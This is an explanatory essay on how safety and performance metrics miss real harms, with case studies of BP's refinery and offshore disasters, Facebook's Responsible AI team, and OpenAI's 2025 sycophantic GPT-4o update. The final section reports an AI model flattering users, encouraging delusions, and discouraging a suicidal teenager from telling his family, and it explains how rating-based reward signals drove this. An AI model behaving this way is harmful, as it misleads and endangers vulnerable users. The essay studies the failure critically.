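At the CSB's urging, BP commissioned an outside review of its five US refineries. Former secretary of state James Baker chaired the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel. It found that BP had reduced personal injuries but had mistaken this for a sign that process safety was acceptable. BP could have made this mistake without being dishonest. The panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, and it noted that other companies also judged process safety by injury rates.

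According to the panel, safety usually had a 30% weight in BP's refinery bonuses, three times the CSB's figure for Texas City. A larger weight on the wrong measure would hardly have helped. The panel also found that refineries under the same corporate management differed considerably. Staff at Cherry Point, in Washington state, spoke openly about problems, while Texas City had gone through eight plant managers since 2000. Incentives from head office were evidently not the only influence on the refineries, although the panel found serious weaknesses at all five sites.

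### Why the good figures were no warning

An invented site shows why an injury rate reveals so little about explosions. Its staff work 2 million hours in a year and suffer 4 injuries. American companies state the rate per 200,000 hours, which is what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

4 ÷ 2,000,000 × 200,000 = 0.4

Suppose the site also has a 2% chance of an explosion each year. The chance of five years without one is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the site's managers will most likely see a low injury rate and no explosions in that time. If neglect raised the yearly chance to 20%, the injury rate would stay at 0.4 until an explosion happened, and the chance of five years without one would still be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

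If an explosion would kill or injure 195 people, as the one at Texas City did, a 2% yearly chance of one adds an average of 3.9 casualties a year. That is about as many as the 4 ordinary injuries, and the casualties are far more serious, but they appear in the records in only one year out of fifty. A manager who halved the ordinary injuries would halve the published rate but reduce the expected casualties by only a quarter.

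Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*, repeated to Congress the Baker Panel's warning that time without an accident does not necessarily mean all is well, and may breed complacency. A single site has too few explosions to learn from, so its managers need to count more frequent events that tend to precede them. At Texas City, one such event was liquid rising above the range of the tower's gauge, which had happened in more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years. The control computer had recorded these events, but no manager had reviewed the records.

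### Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Texas City, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by its contractor, Transocean. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out. The explosion and fire killed 11 people, the rig sank, and about 5 million barrels of oil went into the sea. Senior staff of both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept someone off work.

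The CSB's *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012), a set of preliminary findings, describes a 2004 assessment in which Transocean examined the rig's major accident hazards and made 27 recommendations. Of these, 23 concerned warning signs, protective equipment, storage lockers and disposal containers, three concerned equipment such as smoke detectors and loudspeakers, and one concerned training. None dealt with a blowout or gas rising up the pipe to the rig, both of which the assessors had rated as severe but unlikely. As the arithmetic above suggests, years without a blowout would have given them little reason to change their minds.

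Transocean calculated its safety bonuses from two figures, the injury rate and a "total potential severity rate". After the 11 deaths, it scored itself zero on the injury rate. Its score on the other measure was so high that top executives still received safety bonuses for 2010.

The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, used similar criteria. It gave BP nine safety awards between 1989 and 2009 and Transocean six between 1999 and 2008, mainly for personal safety. BP was a finalist for another when the well blew out.

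The companies also had more specific warnings. Six weeks before the disaster, the rig's crew were slow to respond to a *kick*, an unplanned flow of oil or gas into the well that can precede a blowout. BP investigated the kick only as a geological problem, to lose less drilling time. The number of kicks and the speed of crews' responses would have been useful leading indicators.

BP had learned something from Texas City, but mostly in its refineries. A new management system that covered process safety had only partly reached the Gulf drilling teams, and one senior manager told the CSB that "we were just getting started". In its final report, the CSB (2016) still criticised the lack of process safety measures in individual performance plans. In the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012), BP pointed to substantial changes since the accident.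 Transocean, which had not cooperated with the investigation, said it was gratified that the CSB had recognised its commitment to personal safety.

### Four tiers and a monitor

The CSB had recommended in 2007 that the refining industry and its main union write a standard for process safety indicators, both leading and lagging. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice 754 on 22 April 2010, two days after the blowout, according to API slides. The practice applies to refineries and petrochemical plants, and API did not intend it for offshore rigs.

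The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts the most serious releases, which cause deaths, injuries, major damage or harm to the community. Tier 2 counts smaller releases. Tier 3 counts events that test a safety system, such as those that force a relief valve to open. Tier 4 covers the upkeep of safety protections, such as inspections done on time, action items closed, training completed and emergency drills held. Companies can publish Tiers 1 and 2, but Tiers 3 and 4 stay inside the company because they differ from site to site.

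Under this division, outsiders see the lagging indicators but few of the leading ones. In 2012 the CSB's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, called the standard a positive step but wanted more emphasis on leading indicators. These are most needed at the level of a single refinery, where Tier 1 events are too rare for a manager to detect a gradual decline in safety. In 2025, American refineries reported fewer than one such event each on average.

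The Baker Panel asked BP to develop both kinds of indicator. It also recommended that BP's board appoint an independent monitor to report to it annually, for at least five years, on whether the company was carrying out the panel's advice. BP needed a monitor because staff at each level combined the refineries' figures before passing them up, so senior executives could not see how any one refinery was doing. A 2004 report to the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety without mentioning that year's three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City. A monitor with direct access to the board can bypass that chain, much as a diversity manager with access to executives could question department heads.

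By 2013, BP was tracking overdue inspections, fires and losses of containment in a quarterly report that its executives and a safety committee reviewed. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) accepted this as sufficient, based on information BP supplied.

The CSB did not rule on the industry standard until October 2022, when its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* judged API's work an "Acceptable Alternative Action". The standard contained the indicators that the CSB had asked for, and the drafting committee met the national rules on openness and balance. But the committee had no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders, and nobody from the scientific disciplines or experienced outside industries that the CSB had hoped for. API had invited a broad range of people and membership was voluntary, but the industry still largely decided which of its own failures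 to count.

Progress offshore was slower. Six years after the blowout, a draft CSB report still described "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" in the Gulf (ISHN, 2016). Among oil and gas producers worldwide, the fatal accident rate has fallen by more than 90% since 1985. But explosions, fires and burns still caused 41% of the 32 deaths in 2024, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips*.

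### Have serious events become rarer?

API has published Tier 1 counts for American refineries since 2011. The table gives selected years.

| Year | Refineries reporting | Tier 1 events | Events per 200,000 hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.123 |
| 2012 | 78 | 106 | 0.075 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.095 |
| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.061 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.057 |

The rate fell by 53% over the whole period, but nearly three-quarters of that fall came between the first and second years. API prefers a five-year rolling average because serious events are so rare that single-year rates can be misleading. It reports that this average has fallen by 33% since 2012. However, its 2012 figure averages only 2011 and 2012, so it is heavily weighted towards the exceptional first year. The fall is only 13% when measured from the 2012–2016 average, which leaves out 2011. API says the average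 has levelled off in recent years.

Much therefore depends on what happened in 2011. A second trade association, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), has a fuller series for the early years. Its rate also dropped sharply, by 36%, between 2011 and 2012. The drop was too large to be luck, and a change in the number of refineries cannot explain it, because 105 reported in both years. Managers may have acted quickly once they saw the figures, or staff may have needed a year to learn which events counted. Nobody collected comparable figures before 2011, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

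AFPM's *Health & Safety* says Tier 1 rates halved over the last decade. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the rate for petrochemical plants also fell, by 43% between 2011 and 2022. But there is no comparison group of refineries that did not use the indicators, and other things changed in the same years. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* lists new standards that keep light trailers out of hazardous areas, limit working hours and require safer alternatives to open vent stacks where a vapour cloud could explode. The indicators may have contributed to the decline, which was between 13% and 53%, but the published figures do not show how much.

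The fourth edition of the standard, which API (2026) announced in August, raises the repair costs at which an event enters Tier 1 or Tier 2, to allow for inflation. The change is reasonable, but some events will now drop out of the count even if the plants are no safer, so future comparisons will need extra care.

### When the new indicators become targets

Like an injury rate, a leading indicator can lose its value once people's pay or standing depends on it. Transocean judged its rigs partly by how many cards crews filled in each day with observations of one another's work. Texas City logged 48,000 such observations in 2004. These were leading indicators because they counted precautions rather than injuries, but they had little to do with explosions. An accurate indicator can still miss the danger, as OpenAI's tests of its flattering GPT-4o update later did.

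It is also easy to close an action item on paper without doing the work. Before the explosion, staff at Texas City had marked the study of where to put the trailers as complete without properly analysing the hazard, and had marked an outdated start-up procedure as current. The earlier closure rate of 95% may therefore have included some false closures, and part of the fall after 2003 may have been a drop in these rather than in repairs. Restoring the bonus would have brought back both the repairs and the false closures.

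Counts of releases can fall because people stop reporting them. The refinery's 2005 business plan noted that staff were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". A major fire is hard to hide, but a brief rise in pressure may appear only in a computer log, so the indicators that give the earliest warning tend to be the easiest to manipulate. This is an argument for keeping Tiers 3 and 4 internal, because a company that had to publish its near misses would have a reason to record fewer of them. It also supports letting someone outside the bonus scheme, such as a board's independent monitor, choose a few completed repairs at random and inspect the pipes.

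## Facebook's Responsible AI team

Like BP's managers, who did little with records of leaks and overfilled towers, Facebook made little use of internal studies suggesting that its algorithms pushed users toward more extreme political views. The team that Facebook set up to study the social effects of its algorithms worked mostly on other problems. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, is the main account of the team. Hao spent many hours with the team's leader and interviewed executives and current and former employees, many of whom spoke anonymously.

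### Five people and a broad mandate

In March 2018, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. During the bad publicity that followed, the company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team that would examine the impact of its algorithms on society. Quiñonero had led the group that spread machine learning through the company. His new team began in April 2018 with five people. In 2020 it merged with a group working on privacy and became Responsible AI.

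One early proposal for addressing political polarisation was to use software to identify comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless a reader chose to see them. Members also hoped the team would eventually be able to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. But former employees told Hao it was hard to get money for work that did not help Facebook grow, and many of the team's ideas never got beyond the academic stage.

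In late August 2018, President Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that Facebook, Twitter and Google were biased against conservatives. On 20 September, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's founding. Zuckerberg wanted to know how to remove bias from the models that moderate content. *Bias* here means that an algorithm discriminates between groups of users, for example by showing a job advertisement to white people but not to others. By the end of the meeting, removing bias was the team's top priority, and the team then received more money and staff.

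Isabel Kloumann, a founding member, joined the team with an early tool for measuring bias, later called Fairness Flow. She presented it at a Facebook conference on 2 May 2018, and by then the company had already tried it on job recommendations, according to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*. Zuckerberg therefore did not introduce the subject to the team, and the September meeting expanded a project already under way. The team never received a mandate to change the systems that recommend content.

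### Why bias got the money

Hao traces the decision to Zuckerberg's desire for growth, but the article also describes other causes. The political accusations best explain the timing, since the meeting came three weeks later. Facebook also expected regulation. Schroepfer predicted that Congress would soon pass laws against algorithmic discrimination, and a few months later the US housing department accused Facebook of using inferred traits such as race to decide who saw housing advertisements. That case came too late to have caused the September decision, but it was a good reason to keep funding the work. The political accusations and the threat of regulation are both secondary risks in Power's sense, because the danger was to the company.

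Facebook's desire to protect engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and other use of the platform, explains what the team left out. Engineers tried each new model on a small group of users and discarded it if engagement fell too far. In 2017 the chief product officer, Chris Cox, formed a task force on polarisation, which found that maximising engagement was correlated with polarisation. The task force proposed several remedies, such as recommending a wider range of groups for people to join, but admitted that some of its ideas were "antigrowth". Most of the proposals went no further, and the task force disbanded. Fairness testing was less of a threat to engagement, since a company can even out a model's errors between groups and still rank posts by engagement.

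Performance reviews may have added to the effect. Hao reports that employees' reviews and salaries depended on finishing projects, so they learned to drop any that met resistance from above. She is describing Facebook employees in general and does not show that this influenced Quiñonero's team. Executives did push one project, a model to predict whether someone broadcasting live video was about to attempt suicide. It concerned a highly visible harm and hardly affected engagement. A former researcher called it "more of a PR stunt", because nobody could reliably make such a prediction from a few seconds of video. Facebook replied that the model had identified people at risk and led to more welfare checks, but it did not publish the model's accuracy or how many of the checks found real emergencies.

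Difficulty of measurement does little to explain why work on polarisation lost out at Facebook. According to an internal presentation in 2016, the company's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all decisions to join extremist groups. A former Facebook researcher's team could easily track how users' positions on political issues changed, and repeatedly found that models built to maximise engagement increased polarisation. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a task can lose out because its measure is noisy or because the employer gains little from it. The second reason seems to fit Facebook, since its managers expected to lose engagement if polarisation fell.

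Visibility doesn't explain the team's focus on bias either, since the harms Facebook was best known for were misinformation and hate speech. In 2018 it admitted that it had done too little to stop people using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar, where hate speech had helped to escalate a conflict into genocide against the Rohingya minority. Bias, like workplace discrimination, is largely a diffuse harm. The team got its budget because politicians who could regulate the company accused it of anti-conservative bias, a charge that was later shown to be wrong.

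Quiñonero told Hao that misinformation was the job of other teams, but Hao went through a full list of Facebook's initiatives and found none with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to address it. A spokesperson said that the work was spread among teams with the right expertise. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) gives this some support. It reports that internal studies eventually led the company to stop promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and reshares. Ravi Iyer worked for more than four years on Facebook's effects on society. The Responsible AI team's narrow focus therefore makes the whole company look somewhat more neglectful than it was.

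### What Fairness Flow measures

Fairness Flow divides a model's predictions by group, such as men and women, and compares the model's performance in each. Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) lists some of the checks the tool can run, including whether the data contain enough examples from each group and whether the model systematically overestimates the outcome for one of them.

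*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind the team's methods. To check a model for fairness, the team compares groups at the threshold where the system acts. Suppose a model removes every post it scores above 0.7. If 60% of group A's posts scoring just above 0.7 break the rules but only 40% of group B's do, the model is removing group B's posts on weaker evidence.

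The tool also checks the people who label posts to train the models, by comparing their decisions with those of experts. It uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates the difficulty of a judgement from the judge's readiness to say yes. In the textbook version, *H* is the share of rule-breaking posts that reviewers flag, *F* is the share of harmless posts they flag, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

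ease of judging = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

reviewers' threshold = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Suppose reviewers flag 84% of the rule-breaking posts and 16% of the harmless ones from group A, and 93% and 31% from group B. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well reviewers tell the two kinds of post apart, is about 2 for both groups, so the groups' posts are equally easy to judge. But the threshold for flagging is 0 for group A and about −0.5 for group B, so reviewers need less evidence to flag a post from group B.

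These are careful measures of unequal treatment, but they can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally. If a feed made liberals and conservatives equally hostile to each other, the comparison would show no difference. Ellery Roberts Biddle, of the nonprofit Ranking Digital Rights, asked about extremist groups: "If everyone gets the recommendation, does that mean it was fair?"

The team recognised that fairness involved more than this. Bakalar and colleagues distinguish the fairness of a product's goals, of the company's policies and of their implementation, and suggest that a product's leaders might need to fundamentally rethink it if it is unfair. They developed detailed measurements only for implementation. This is some evidence that the team's work drifted toward what can be measured, though the drift happened within the topic of fairness and does not explain why the company chose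 that topic.

The team also lacked authority. No product team had to use Fairness Flow, and nobody enforced the guidelines on which definition of fairness to apply. In a case study, the Responsible AI team explained that a fair misinformation detector should flag more conservative posts if conservatives shared more misinformation, and likewise for liberals. Members of Facebook's policy team held instead that a detector should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that these policy team members had blocked a medical misinformation detector because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Many of these disputes came before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so they do not show that the tool failed. But an optional test risks symbolic compliance, and this one had less force than a diversity manager who could question a promotion.

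### Facebook's reply

Facebook denied that it had worked on bias to protect growth or to prepare for regulation. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had set up the team because it was the right thing to do. Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote on Twitter that Hao's article was full of factual errors and wrongly assumed bad intentions, according to The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021). He blamed cable news and talk radio for American polarisation, which had begun before Facebook existed, and pointed to countries where people used Facebook just as much but polarisation had fallen.

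On 31 March 2021, Facebook published a description of its Fairness Flow tool. VentureBeat interpreted it as a response to Hao's article, which Facebook did not mention. Facebook called fairness one area of responsibility among several, including polarisation and misinformation. It confirmed that the tool was optional, said it hoped to require fairness assessments eventually, and noted that the tool could not analyse every kind of model. Facebook's description supports Hao's account of the team's work but does not establish motive.

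That month, Cox and Facebook's head of research had also told employees in a memo that research did not generally support the view that Facebook drives polarisation. The memo, obtained by BuzzFeed News, cited academic studies but none of the company's internal findings, even though Cox had set up the 2017 task force. Daniel Kreiss, who studies the internet and politics at the University of North Carolina, thought the memo broadly matched the published research but did not clear Facebook.

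### Did the feed make people more hostile?

The team's neglect of polarisation matters only if ranking affects polarisation. Most experiments have tested *affective polarisation*, which is hostility toward the other party. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel toward each party on a scale from 0 to 100.

The largest tests of whether feeds affect polarisation took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with outside academics, who had the final say on the analysis. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 users for three months. It reduced content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. It found no measurable effect on affective polarisation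 or on seven other measures of political attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not change significantly.

One criticism is that Facebook changed its normal feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, some of them to reduce the reach of unreliable news. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a version of the normal feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. According to Courthouse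 News, the study's independent observer said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The criticism applies most strongly to the findings on misinformation and less directly to those on polarisation, which Bagchi and colleagues did not measure.

Iyer and Schroeder raise a more basic problem. The experimenters changed individual feeds for three months while the users' friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. If ranking by engagement leads politicians to write angrier posts, everyone will be affected, including the control group. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) makes the same point. It also found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm left readers with a worse view of their political opponents than posts from a chronological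 feed, though it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

Later experiments changed feeds more precisely. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 X users without the company's help. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. After a week, people shown fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did, and people shown more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The uncertainty is considerable, as the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

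*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as American polarisation normally grows in two and a half years. The effect on a broader index of polarisation was 0.027 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues had confidently ruled out only effects of 0.12 or more, over four times as large, so the null results of 2020 do not contradict this finding. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

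The extension also had little effect on how long people used the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, about 22 seconds, and time on X rose slightly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect on phones could be different. Even 22 seconds matters to a company that sells advertising to billions of people. Facebook's managers did not have these results in 2018, but they could have run the experiment themselves.

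Switching off a feed algorithm may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative in their policy priorities, but switching it off had little effect. This may help explain why turning off Facebook's ranking changed so little in 2020, although the X study found no effect on affective polarisation.

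The harm that the team did not address was therefore probably real but small for each person, at least over a few months. The experiments did not establish the effects over several years or on the people most prone to extremism.

### Ethics staff at other companies

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, by Rakova and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. It reports that organisations commonly acted on responsible AI only when outsiders such as journalists or regulators put pressure on them, which is close to what Hao describes at Facebook. This makes it less likely that Facebook's team was an exception, but the two accounts are not entirely independent. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the researchers, was also among the experts who told Hao that the team's work seemed oddly removed from the company's main problems.

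Ali and colleagues' 25 interviewees described a demand for metrics and a risk to careers, both of which may push teams towards visible, measurable harms. The researchers thought the personal risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Facebook's team was better off in that it had a measurement tool and the chief executive's interest, but it got them by working on a problem he wanted to solve.

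Both studies suggest that the pressures at Facebook are common, but they cannot show how common, because people who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated or unusually committed. Staff also described their own experiences, so the interviews do not show which harms their companies neglected as a result.

### What became of the team

Ali and colleagues' interviewees also complained of constant reorganisations, which broke up the relationships their work depended on. In November 2023, The Information reported a similar reorganisation at Meta, which had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Meta said these employees would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

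The work on bias in advertising had stronger legal backing. In 2022, Meta settled the housing case with the Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements. An outside reviewer would check the results, and a court would oversee the settlement until June 2026. No comparable law required Meta to measure polarisation.

Meta also had staff who reviewed new features for privacy and other risks before launch. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still handle new and complex issues, but the documents showed it was considering automation for sensitive areas such as risks to young people and the spread of falsehoods.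 In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation, saying that automated checks were more consistent. That may well be true for known requirements such as deleting data on time, but a questionnaire will cover an effect like polarisation only if somebody has thought to include it.

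## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update

The tests a company runs before releasing an AI model can have the same gap. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI had run many tests on the new version, but none for flattery.

Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples from users. One told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them. Another said that after an hour's conversation it insisted they were a messenger from God. Sycophancy is much harder to see when a chatbot agrees with a lonely or deluded person every day for months than when someone posts a silly compliment online.

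### A reward for pleasing people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update's release, explains what went wrong. Engineers adjust a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

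An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply to a bad business plan 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the total is the main score plus *w* times the users' score, the flattering reply wins when

0.6 + 0.9*w* > 0.8 + 0.4*w*

which means when *w* is more than 0.4. Two changes that each raised *w* from zero to 0.25 would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would bring it to 0.5 and training would start to favour flattery. OpenAI likewise reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

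Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that a thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up. People press thumbs-down out of frustration, usually because something went wrong, but they may press thumbs-up just because an answer was pleasant.

### What OpenAI checked before launch

OpenAI says it scores a new model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality with offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. Experienced staff also talk with each new model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It used tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a release. It also tested its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with bioweapons, and outside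 testers tried to make them misbehave. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on some users. The version known inside the company as HH did best, as users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone judged after this trial that HH felt off.

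OpenAI and its employees disagree about how specific this warning was. OpenAI says some testers found the model "slightly off" but worried more about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Either way, the testers' unease was the closest thing OpenAI had to an early sign of the problem. Managers weighed it against good offline scores and a successful user trial and decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

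OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the difficulty of measuring it is a poor excuse. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not finished them.

Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, explains the decision sympathetically. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release. Researchers spend their careers improving measured scores, and with so many scores, they can easily assume that the scores cover everything that matters. He also thinks relying on a tester's impression feels risky, because it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with a model that seems odd.

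### Why the user trial favoured flattery

User approval counted as success in the trial. Since people tend to enjoy praise, a more flattering model could earn better ratings and more return visits, making the harm look like an improvement. The trial's measures also included the thumbs ratings that had skewed the training, so it was hardly an independent check. A larger trial would have reduced noise but would not have corrected this bias.

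Averages would also have hidden harm to a small group. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version and 15 of them become so attached to it that they double their use. If their use was average before, total use rises by 0.15%. A rise that small would be unlikely to prompt an investigation, and a manager who noticed it would probably be pleased.

A few days of use also cannot show how a chatbot affects someone over several months. In its first statement after the withdrawal, which Georgetown Law quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Part of the bias might be fixable. Lambert cites the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A stranger reading the exchange has less reason to enjoy the compliments, but may also know too little about the user to recognise bad advice.

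### Withdrawal to another flattering version

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

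OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG, which it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had made gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI therefore removed the version that had caused a public outcry and kept a less notorious one with the same fault, to preserve improvements its tests could measure.

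### Studies of attachment

A month before the update, OpenAI had published research it did with the MIT Media Lab on emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, in more than 3 million conversations that no human read. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most of these heavy users rarely or never showed the cues, but the most emotional tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users stayed about the same or showed fewer cues, but a small group showed more.

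The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. Questionnaires measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and *problematic use*, meaning compulsive or excessive use.

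For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Time spent predicted outcomes more consistently than the use of voice or text. Participants who used ChatGPT longer each day ended lonelier and more dependent, had more problematic use and saw less of other people.

This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to spend beyond the daily minimum. People with less social contact at the start also tended to use ChatGPT more. The correlation between total use and the change in social contact was −0.217, so differences in use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change. The trial had no group without a chatbot, more than 60% of recruits did not finish, and Phang and colleagues warn that 28 days may be too short to see any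 meaningful change. Neither study varied how flattering the model was, so nobody could have predicted HH's behaviour from their results.

Phang and colleagues did warn, however, that effects on a small population might go unnoticed in averages across the whole platform. A month later, OpenAI judged HH partly on such averages from its user trial. The company has said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

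The research had little influence on the product either. The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. That criticism had some basis, but a reminder to take a break is an easy precaution. OpenAI introduced it only months later, after reports of severe harm. OpenAI had roughly followed Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep hard-to-measure work separate, but the researchers' findings did not change what the product team did.

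### From lawsuits to standard tests

In early 2025 OpenAI did not know how many of its users were in distress. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, because the law required it, material related to child abuse, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological crisis. In March, Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, but the company could not tell from the emails how common such cases were.

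In August the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line to Raine but had also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful-death suits, and the Times had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

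OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in late October 2025, gave the company's first estimates of scale. The last column shows these estimates applied to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around then.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
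| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

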